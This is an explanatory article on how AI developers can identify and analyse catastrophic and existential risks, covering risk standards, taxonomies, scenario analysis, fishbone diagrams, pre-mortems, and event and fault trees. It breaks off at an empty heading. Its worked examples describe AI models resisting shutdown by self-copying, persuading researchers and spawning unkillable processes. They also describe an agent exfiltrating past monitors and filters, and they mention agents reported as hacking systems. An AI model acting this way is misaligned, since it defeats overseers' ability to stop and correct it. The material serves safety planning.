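# How AI developers can identify, analyse and compare existential risks from AI

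## What a risk assessment of advanced AI has to establish

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the people responsible should go ahead as planned. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have long done such assessments. Developers, meaning the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now have to do them too, and the harms they have to consider include human extinction.

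An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent collapse or loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers the possibility of very large harm, such as a million deaths or more, and includes existential risk as its most severe form. Writers differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, set the threshold loosely at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Much of the analysis is the same for both categories. An engineered virus might kill two million people or nearly everyone, and in either case an analyst has to work out how somebody could make and release it.

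Researchers usually sort the causes by human intent. Misuse risks involve someone who means to do harm, such as a terrorist group that uses a model to obtain a pathogen. Accident risks involve harm that no human intended. They include loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer never wanted and gains power at human expense. Structural risks come from economic, political and social forces acting together, such as competition that leads developers to cut corners on safety. A single catastrophe can involve all three. For example, a race between developers might shorten testing, leaving a flaw in a model that criminals then exploit. Classifying this event as misuse would hide two earlier points at which someone could have prevented it.

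### The three steps, and what comes after them

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), usually cited as ISO 31000. It offers guidance for organisations of any size or sector and is not intended for certification. It divides risk assessment into three steps.

Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at biology. The developer has identified one risk once it has written down that a small group without training might use the model to produce a dangerous virus. ISO asks organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, and the developer controls neither the group nor the firms that sell laboratory supplies.

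Analysis means working out the nature of the risk and, where possible, its level. Here that means estimating how many such groups there are, how much the model would raise their chance of success (its uplift), how often the filters on the model would fail, and how many people would die. The filters are controls, ISO's word for any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and the analysis includes how well they work.

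Evaluation compares the result with criteria that the organisation has already chosen. ISO recommends setting these criteria at the beginning, though they can be revised later. The order matters because a company that picks its limit after seeing the estimate can always pick one that it meets. After the comparison, the organisation may decide to do nothing further, keep the existing controls, analyse the risk more, consider treating it, or reconsider its objectives.

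Once an assessment has established what the risk is, the separate step of treatment changes the risk or settles who bears it. An organisation can stop the activity that creates the risk, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly retain it. It then has to assess again, because a treatment may fail or create new risks. Finally, it has to decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable.

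Parts of standard risk management fit catastrophes badly. Insurance, for example, shifts the financial loss but doesn't prevent deaths. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of unsettled questions at each stage of the process, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) therefore count only measures that reduce harm, and leave out transferring or accepting it. They also prefer a narrower definition of risk than the one in ISO 31000, which is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That definition includes good outcomes and depends on the organisation's own objectives, although an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company. The narrower definition, from the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, is based on the probability and severity of harm to people.

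### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a list in which each line holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

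The definition separates a risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on a liner is a small one. For AI, a dangerous capability is a hazard. A test showing that a model can help design a toxin partly answers the first question but doesn't answer the second, because the risk also depends on who can access the capability and what obstacles they face.

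Kaplan and Garrick thought the common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. An invented example with three scenarios for one model over one year shows what this definition leaves out.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
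| A | 5% | 1,000 | 6.01% |
| B | 1% | 1 million | 1.01% |
| C | 0.01% | 1 billion | 0.01% |

The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up, which is valid only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive. Plotting these sums against deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its deaths and adding the results gives 110,050 expected deaths, of which scenario C supplies 100,000. This total therefore depends almost entirely on C's probability, the number that is hardest to defend. Changing it from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the total about ninefold, even though A and B are unchanged. The curve at least shows where the change came from. Kaplan and Garrick also argued that one curve is not enough, and that expressing uncertainty about the probabilities themselves takes a family of curves. Where there are several kinds of damage, such as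 deaths and lost property, they let $x$ stand for several numbers at once, which keeps the kinds separate but does not rank them.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a measure of somebody's state of knowledge. They used a lottery to give probability a fixed meaning. To call an event 0.632 likely is to be as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, people can put a probability on something that has never happened, and a shortage of data is no reason to avoid doing so, because probability is meant for exactly that situation. Every probability given for an AI catastrophe is a measure of what a person or group believes on the evidence they have, and it can be badly wrong even if the calculations are correct.

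### Why methods from nuclear power and aviation transfer only in part

The precedent for numerical risk assessment is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the study as the first large-scale attempt to split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them into an estimate for the whole. The same method can be applied to AI, but without much of what made the reactor study's numbers believable.

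The most obvious gap in assessing AI risk is the lack of a historical record. Koessler and Schuett write that AI catastrophes have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice. Databases of smaller AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may include the events that drew the most attention and miss the most likely or most severe ones. Many safeguards are also too recent to have a sustained history of use. US aviation rules, by contrast, cap the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can use such a strict limit only if they have some way to estimate how often parts fail.

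Older methods also assume that analysts can list the ways a system might fail before it does. A reactor has a bounded set of components, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error in its output. Jackson and colleagues regard this as the crucial difference.

The worry about missing scenarios arose earlier in nuclear safety. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no finite analysis can cover an infinite list of possible accidents, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts left out. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category, $s_{N+1}$, for all scenarios not otherwise listed, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. They added that any alternative to building reactors also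 has unlisted scenarios, so an incomplete list alone cannot settle whether to build them.

Both replies are weaker for AI. A long period without incident is evidence about next year if next year's system is much like last year's, but a model with new abilities has almost no such record. Every option has unlisted scenarios, but they may be more probable for some options than for others. The unknowns in training an unprecedented system are plausibly larger than those in waiting six months. Adding a line for unlisted scenarios is still worthwhile because it makes the team estimate the probability of what it hasn't thought of, though that estimate is unlikely to be well founded.

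AI systems change quickly. Developers fine-tune models, connect them to tools and replace them with stronger ones, so an assessment can go out of date while the product keeps its name. An assessment can also understate what the tested model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built the model into their own products.

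### The 2023 review and its ten techniques

The starting point for this subject is a review by Koessler and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They examined which risk assessment techniques AI developers could borrow from other industries. They collected more than 100, starting with those catalogued in the standard IEC 31010:2019 and adding methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories.

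They used four criteria to shorten the list. A technique had to apply to risks to society as well as to the business, and it could not neglect events of low probability and high impact. They dropped techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because AI company staff did not yet seem to have routine tasks whose failure could cause a catastrophe. They also dropped many hardware-reliability techniques. They say developers should reconsider both exclusions if, for example, employees start overseeing a dangerous system or one AI system has to keep another in check.

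Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that handle complex interactions, combine different people's views and give some clarity about the future. They generally preferred qualitative methods because numbers for unprecedented events are so hard to get, but they included some quantitative ones because numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare. Where several techniques were very similar, they kept one.

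| Step | Technique | Purpose | Koessler and Schuett's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develop possible futures and look for risks in them | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Trace a risk back to its causes | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories and find gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how causes and effects interact | Recommended |
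| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert judgements | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how events affect one another's likelihood | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Place controls between causes, event and consequences | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Find ways in which control of a system can fail | Encouraged |
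| Evaluation | Checklists | Standardise questions for frequent decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The grades are the two authors' judgement of how useful each technique would be, made without evidence from trials at AI companies. The authors describe their suggestions as fairly general and say that the ten techniques "will not be sufficient to assess catastrophic risks from AI". The review left out methods made specifically for AI, which they say developers also need. The main ones are model evaluations, which test a model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies.

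### When to assess, and for which decision

Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one.

Before training, a developer has to decide whether to start the run, how large to make it, and what security must be in place first. The model does not exist yet, so the assessment relies on forecasts and what earlier models could do. Koessler and Schuett propose repeating it before the final large run, before fine-tuning and even before the evaluations, because a dangerous model could do harm during testing.

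An assessment before internal use helps the developer decide which employees may use the model and which company systems it may access. Keeping a model from the public removes most opportunities for outsiders to misuse it, but does much less to prevent theft or loss of control, since an internal model may have access to the developer's code and computers. An assessment before release helps the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. After an incident, the developer has to decide whether to restrict or withdraw the system, and whether its earlier estimate was wrong. If the incident followed a path that the team had rated as very unlikely, the team has reason to recheck other ratings it made in the same way.

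Koessler and Schuett also recommend reviewing assessments at regular intervals and whenever circumstances change. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe in *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities, that major development and deployment decisions depend on these assessments. This is true only if a company lets the results affect its decisions. Koessler and Schuett warn that using a risk assessment technique may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results.

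### What the law asks for

Risk assessment is no longer entirely voluntary for AI developers. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice commits signatories to systemic risk modelling (working out how harm could occur) and systemic risk estimation (judging how likely and severe it is).

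In the United States, the duties come from state legislation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are similar. Apart from this legislation, 16 developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

None of this specifies how a developer should arrive at an estimate. Jackson and colleagues find that the AI Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments leave most details of the method undefined. The Code of Practice comes closest by requiring "state of the art" methods, but it does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what they are. Two developers could therefore both meet the requirement, one with a page of qualitative description and the other with a numerical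 model of each scenario, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for comparing them.

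## Finding risks with taxonomies, scenarios and cause diagrams

A developer needs a list of risks before it can estimate or rank them. A team can brainstorm one in an afternoon, but people in a meeting mostly name the risks they already talk about. Structured methods, such as taxonomies, scenario analysis and the fishbone method, are meant to help the team find others. With each method, the team chooses early on which categories, futures or disasters to consider, and it will tend to miss whatever that choice leaves out.

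Koessler and Schuett suggest that developers identify the risks from the particular model they are about to train or release, and also list every relevant risk from AI in general, which risk managers call the risk universe. The general list takes longer to build, but a team can reuse it by checking which entries apply to each new model.

### Taxonomies and their empty cells

To build a taxonomy, a team collects the risks it already knows about, looks for a way to sort them, and tries to fill the gaps. Ideally, each risk belongs in exactly one category. Strictly speaking, a taxonomy is based on data and a typology on concepts, though many schemes mix the two. There is no data on AI catastrophes, so Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies for the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies for their sources, such as dangerous capabilities.

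A plain list of categories reveals few gaps. Clarke's 2022 typology of existential risks from AI has four categories: takeover by a misaligned AI that seeks power, AI that worsens another existential risk, AI that worsens the conditions behind such risks, and conflict between powerful AI systems. A team that has thought only about takeover would learn from the other three, but the list wouldn't help it find a fifth. Crossing two dimensions in a table works better, because the team has to fill each cell or explain why it is empty.

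Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a grid in 2022 for accident risks. One dimension is the technical source of misalignment, or why a system pursues something its designers didn't want. In specification gaming, the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their mistake. For example, a system rewarded for good reviews might learn to fake them. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that matched the intended one during training. The other dimension is the path to catastrophe, which is either a misaligned system seeking power or several systems interacting to produce a disaster. Kenton and colleagues then placed published accounts of AI catastrophe in the grid, and the numbers below are the totals for each cell.

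| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both sources together | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI seeks power | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Several systems interact | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A team can look for scenarios that fit the two empty cells. Suppose many companies use AI agents to buy supplies, and the designers correctly reward those agents for good service. During training, good service always coincided with large stocks, so the agents learned to hoard. When a shortage comes, they all hoard the same medicines and grain. This scenario may never lead to an existential catastrophe, but it gives the team a new case to examine. A cell may also be empty because the combination is impossible or because nobody found it interesting enough to write up, and the team has to work out which. The grid covers only accidents, so even a full grid would leave out deliberate misuse, such as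 a terrorist attack with a virus.

Combining more dimensions can reveal risks that the original researchers didn't list. Avin and colleagues (2018) classified global catastrophes by the critical system affected, the way the harm spreads and the reason prevention fails, but mentioned AI only as a weapon. Koessler and Schuett used the same dimensions to come up with a scenario in which food supplies collapse after farming and distribution come to rely entirely on AI because people trust it too readily.

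The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database by Slattery and colleagues, collects risks that other people have already described, so it cannot include a risk that nobody has written about. It sorts about 1,700 risks into 24 subdomains, which 272 experts have since ranked. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap, so there are fewer than 1,700 distinct risks. A team can go through the 24 subdomains in a day and ask whether its model could contribute to each. However, a single subdomain can cover very different scenarios. One about weapons, for example, would cover both a state laboratory and a lone poisoner, who need different help and face different obstacles.

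*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It plots 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by persistence and severity. It uses economic impact as a proxy for severity, and both scales run arbitrarily from 0 to 100. The plot helps divide loss of control into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These degrees are useful for a team whose list goes straight from normal operation to takeover, since the team may first notice trouble at the milder degrees. The boundaries between degrees could move if someone thought of a scenario unlike the original 12.

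Good taxonomies also take a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett still advise developers to maintain at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk, because any single one will probably miss something important. They also recommend updating the typologies every three or six months.

### Working forward from driving forces

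Scenario analysis begins with driving forces, the events and trends that will shape the developer's world. The team picks a few and combines their possible outcomes in every consistent way. Two forces with two possible outcomes each give a matrix of four futures. The team then writes a story explaining how each future came about before asking what risks that future would bring. Writing the story first makes it harder for the team to imagine only futures that lead to a disaster it already had in mind.

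Suppose a developer planning for the next two years picks two forces. One is how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones. The other is whether the leading developers race or agree to slow their releases. The matrix might look like this.

| | Developers race | Developers agree to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **Open models catch up within months** | Criminals soon have every new capability without safeguards, and developers cut testing to stay ahead | Users move to open models that have weaker safeguards, and the agreement starts to break down |
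| **Open models stay years behind** | Developers use untested models internally to speed up their own research, and one escapes control | A few companies hold all the strongest systems |

The bottom-right future is worth writing out because it might look like the safest. In it, four companies have the only systems above a certain level of ability. They release new ones slowly and test them with the same method. Governments come to depend on these companies for defence against cyberattacks. After a year, the models inside the companies are far ahead of anything outsiders can examine. The team then looks for risks in this story. A flaw in the shared test would let the same kind of dangerous model through at all four companies. A thief who stole one model would gain a much larger advantage than in the other futures. The people running the four companies might gain more power than any government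 could check. A team that only asked how its model might hurt someone could easily miss this last risk.

Koessler and Schuett also recommend using the technique for emergencies. Participants list worst cases, such as a leaked model or one that "escapes" onto the internet, then work out what further harm each could cause. If events later keep following one of the stories, the developer has an early warning that it is heading towards that story's risks.

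There is little evidence that scenarios written this way come true, so they shouldn't serve as forecasts. The procedure also gives no guidance on which forces to choose, so the results depend largely on who takes part. If the team in the example had picked military use and the supply of chips, it would have written four quite different scenarios and might never have thought of a shared testing flaw.

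### Working backward from one event

The fishbone method, which the Japanese quality-control specialist Kaoru Ishikawa developed for manufacturing, works backwards from an undesired event to its causes. The team writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods or management. Along each bone, the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In aviation, the event might be a burst tyre. One cause under equipment is a mismatched pair of tyres, perhaps because a mechanic replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

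Koessler and Schuett propose examining how an AI model might avoid being shut down during an evaluation by looking at the model's abilities and tendencies, the researchers and the evaluation process. The table lists possible causes under each of these categories and adds a category for the computing environment.

| Bone | How might it contribute? | How might that occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It copies itself elsewhere before the test ends | It finds a password, and its training rewarded finishing a task at almost any cost |
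| Researchers | A researcher decides not to stop it | The model convinces them that the run is about to produce an important result |
| Evaluation process | Nobody is watching at the critical moment | One researcher leaves before the next has logged in |
| Computing environment | The shutdown command doesn't stop every copy | The model may start new processes that the command doesn't cover |

The team then keeps asking why. It finds that one researcher can leave before the next has logged in because the company schedules no overlap between shifts, and that there is no overlap because the company staffs evaluations as if they were ordinary computing jobs. By starting with a question about a dangerous model, the team has found a staffing problem that the company could fix within a week. After finishing the diagram, the team checks that it covers technical, human and organisational causes and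 decides which matter most. Another version of the method replaces the categories with the steps of development in order, from gathering data to monitoring the released product.

A fishbone diagram is quick and simple to make, but it handles only straight chains of cause and effect. It can't show a loop in which one developer shortens its testing because a rival released a model early, and the rival then shortens its own testing in response. Koessler and Schuett add that the method sometimes only displays what people already know, since asking "why?" doesn't always help experts who have thought about a problem for years. The method also needs an event to start from, so a team that hasn't imagined a model sabotaging the training of its successor won't diagram the causes of that event.

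### Searching from the system's features

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) developed probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a method that starts from the features of the AI system. In older industries, this kind of assessment takes failure rates from historical records. The AI version uses a structured search for hazards instead. Jackson and colleagues describe four groups of features that assessors go through. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as making plans. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as virology. Affordances are actions the system's surroundings allow, such as sending email or spending money. Impact domains are the parts of the world the system could affect.

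For each feature, assessors ask whether it is a bottleneck, how it interacts with the others, and what could go wrong if the system is good at it and if it is bad at it. For example, a model that knows virology and can order laboratory supplies might help an attacker make a pathogen if it is competent, or cause a leak by giving an honest laboratory the wrong safety instructions if it is incompetent. A team that tests only for dangerous skill would overlook the leak. Access to suppliers may be a bottleneck for the attack, since without it the attacker has to find the materials some other way, but removing that access would not prevent the bad instructions.

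The assessors then trace pathways forward from a feature to the harm it could cause, and backward from a harmed part of society to the features that would make the harm possible. They rate what they find on standard scales, record their assumptions and uncertainties, and give each risk a band instead of a single probability.

Assessors search through features, so they don't have to start from a well-known scenario. When a developer gives a model a new tool, for example, they have a new affordance to check. But ten entries in each of the four groups would give 10,000 combinations of one from each, so assessors have to judge which ones to pursue, and they may skip an odd but deadly one. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so this isn't an independent endorsement. A trial in which teams using the method found more hazards than teams without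 it would be stronger evidence than good coverage on paper.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a plan has already failed and explain how it happened. This changes the social situation as much as the reasoning, because people who would hesitate to predict failure in front of colleagues can describe a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published an analysis in 2026 of how AI could be used in a major terrorist attack. Its co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, described the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, following thresholds in some AI laws. It concluded that such an attack would probably involve either a closed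 model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. Casper said that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that anyone can find about 15,000 of these uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them.

A developer of open models therefore has to include altered copies in its list of risks, as well as the model it tested. A developer of closed models learns that its best safeguards may only delay an attacker until an open model catches up, which Casper said takes about six months. The exercise examines in depth one kind of disaster, far smaller than extinction, so it is a poor way to discover other kinds. Its second purpose was to prepare for a better-informed discussion after such an attack, if one occurs.

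The Windows on Theory blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is a broader example. It looks back from an imagined failure and reviews several bad outcomes. Its author is particularly worried about concentration of power, so he distrusts safety measures that hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between developers or restrict advanced AI to a few people. A team that lists only what its model could do would miss these hazards, because they come from the safeguards.

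### Writing disasters and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that an insurer can't price a disaster nobody has described. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has thought of. The aim is to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

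In this procedure, a group of narrators writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the actors, their actions and the order of events. Underwriters, the specialists who set terms for insurance, then estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for events that really happen. The organisation running the exercise combines all this into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and begins another round.

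In one sample story, a would-be terrorist uses a chemistry model to choose a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory to make it, and spreads it on the New York subway during the morning rush, exposing 5,000 passengers. Preferred stories include at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. Here, a system that monitors requests to the model might alert the security services before the terrorist reaches a laboratory, so the story also suggests a safeguard. Any story that specifies a time and place has a probability close to zero, so it is more useful to estimate the probability of the class of attacks it represents. Someone has to define that class so that the underwriters don't count the same attack twice under different stories.

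The mathematics describes what an analyst loses by relying on history alone. Suppose the underwriters judge that a class of catastrophe occurs at a rate $\lambda$ per year with an average loss $\xi$, so the expected annual loss is $\lambda\xi$. An analyst who doesn't speculate has only a probability $\pi$ of thinking of this class unaided. Compared with the underwriters' estimate, the average error is

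$$(\pi - 1)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If the event comes once a century on average and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of the event will underestimate this loss by an average of $400 million a year. The result is correct but modest, because it only says that leaving a positive number out of a sum makes the sum smaller. The paper measures the error against the underwriters' figure, which may be wrong. It also assumes that mistakes about the size of losses average out to zero, and acknowledges that nobody can check this without a real catastrophe.

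Narrators may also exaggerate risks. Their job is to make a disaster convincing, and someone who has just spent a week doing so is badly placed to judge how likely it is. One inflated estimate could be enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology. Separate underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a low frequency. The separation plausibly also helps the narrators, since they can propose something strange without having to defend an estimate of how likely it is.

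How well this works depends on how accurately the underwriters estimate frequency. In their formal argument, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the disaster gets larger, but the opposite seems more likely for human extinction. Underwriters are good at pricing fires and storms because they have seen thousands of claims, and they have no such record for extinction. Keeping them apart from the narrators protects them from being swayed by a persuasive story but doesn't make up for that lack of experience.

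### Carpenter's case for a public exercise

*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes that it already runs for terrorism. In an annual data call, the Treasury publishes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

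*Dark Speculation* argues that the government can get answers that a private exercise could not. Under the federal terrorism programme, all but the smallest insurers have been required to respond since 2017, and at least 90% do. Federal estimates suggest that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, whereas the insurance market Lloyd's drew on 57 underwriting firms for its scenario exercises in 2023. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. The paper also argues that companies acting alone will probably write too few stories, because a good one helps everyone who reads it, including competitors.

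An AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, whereas the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios are local. Carpenter and colleagues reply to this objection that insurers already think about many of the same kinds of damage, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. The precedent is weaker than this suggests, because in the data call insurers estimate their losses if the attack happens, not how likely it is. For AI, likelihood is harder to estimate than losses, and *Dark Speculation* relies on estimates of likelihood to keep frightening stories in proportion.

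Attackers could learn from published stories. A misaligned AI system could also read them and favour harmful actions that its overseers haven't described. *Dark Speculation* concedes both points and suggests keeping some stories private, though this would also withhold them from companies that could use them.

### How a team can tell that its list is too short

One check is to have two teams make lists without talking to each other. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, putting it back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similar arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many risks both teams have missed. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ risks, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

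$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team lists 40 risks and the other lists 30, with 10 on both. The estimated total is 120. The teams have found 60 different risks between them, so about half are still missing. If 25 risks had been on both lists, the estimate would be 48 and the teams would have found 45 of them.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams have probably read the same papers, and some risks are much better known than others, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Broad headings have the same effect, since two teams that both write "cyberattack" appear to agree even if they had different attacks in mind. Matching lists may therefore only show that the teams think alike, though lists that barely overlap are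 still good evidence that something is missing.

Developers can also check their lists of risks against real incidents. In 2026, according to Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went rogue and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States. A developer can check whether its list, as it stood before these breaches, had a matching entry. If the list includes hacking only as misuse directed by a human criminal, it has no entry for an agent that breaks into a company on its own. The team should then look for other risks that it filed under misuse only because it assumed a person would have to intend them.

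Incidents reveal a risk only if it can occur on a scale that humanity survives. Carpenter and colleagues warn about what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A list of risks that covers every incident so far could still omit the most important risk.

Outsiders may notice risks that developers miss. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges developers to give conventional terrorist threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. This advice has some merit, because terrorists have generally preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. It matters less for existential risk, since bombs and guns are very unlikely to kill billions of people.

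*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that public AI risk scenarios tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. It also finds that researchers quantify what they can measure more than what matters most. A developer that builds its list of risks from the tests it already runs will have the same bias.

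None of these checks shows when a team can stop looking for risks. A workshop may produce nothing new only because its participants have run out of ideas, so the common instinct to stop at that point can be wrong. *Dark Speculation* proposes a more formal rule, which is to hold another round as long as its expected benefits, from better estimates and new safeguards, exceed its cost. To apply this rule, a team has to estimate the value of identifying a catastrophe it hasn't yet imagined, which it doesn't know. The paper accepts that if new kinds of catastrophe keep becoming imaginable, the best policy might be never to stop.

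In practice, a developer stops looking for risks when it has to make a decision, so it should treat its list as unfinished. It can reopen the list when a model gains an ability or a tool, or when an incident fits no entry. It can also put some effort into safeguards that don't depend on having predicted the cause of a failure. For example, being able to withdraw a model within minutes helps with many failures that nobody listed, unless the model prevents its own withdrawal.

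## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and combining the probabilities

Decomposition means splitting a scenario into parts, estimating each one, and calculating the probability of the whole from those estimates. For example, few people could put a sensible probability on an AI agent copying itself out of a company's network. They may do better at estimating how often the monitoring software misses an attempt, or how quickly the security team answers an alarm at night. Decomposition helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and the assessor combines them correctly.

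### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and runs forward, splitting wherever things could go differently. The assessor estimates the probability of each branch given everything before it. In an invented example, an agent in an internal test tries to copy itself to an outside server. A monitor flags 90% of such attempts, and staff stop 95% of the flagged attempts in time. A network filter blocks 80% of the flagged attempts that staff are too late to stop. It blocks only 60% of the attempts the monitor misses, because those are probably the cleverer ones.

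| Monitor | Staff | Network filter | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the attempt | Stop it in time | Not needed | Contained | 85.5% |
| Flags the attempt | Too late | Blocks the copy | Contained | 3.6% |
| Flags the attempt | Too late | Fails | Escapes | 0.9% |
| Misses the attempt | No alarm | Blocks the copy | Contained | 6.0% |
| Misses the attempt | No alarm | Fails | Escapes | 4.0% |

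Each probability in the last column is the product of the branches along its row. Adding the two escapes gives 4.9%. The multiplication follows a rule that holds for any sequence of events:

$$P(A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is the probability of the second event given that the first has already happened. This may be very different from how likely the second event looks today.

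A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backward. Unlike a fishbone diagram, it shows how the causes combine. Causes that must all occur go under an AND gate, and causes that are each enough on their own go under an OR gate. In the example, a copy escapes if the filter fails AND nobody stops the agent. Nobody stops the agent if the monitor misses the attempt OR the staff are too late. For causes that are independent of one another, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the formulas are:

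$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The OR formula finds the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from one. Here the chance that nobody stops the agent is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.95$, or 14.5%. Multiplying by a 20% failure rate for the filter gives 2.9%, well below the 4.9% from the event tree. The result is lower only because this calculation assumes that the filter works as well against the clever attempts as against the rest.

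A fault tree is useful even without numbers. Jackson and colleagues mention minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. This example has two: the filter fails and the monitor misses the attempt, or the filter fails and the staff are too late. A better filter would help in both cases, while faster staff would help only in the second.

### An early fault tree for superintelligence

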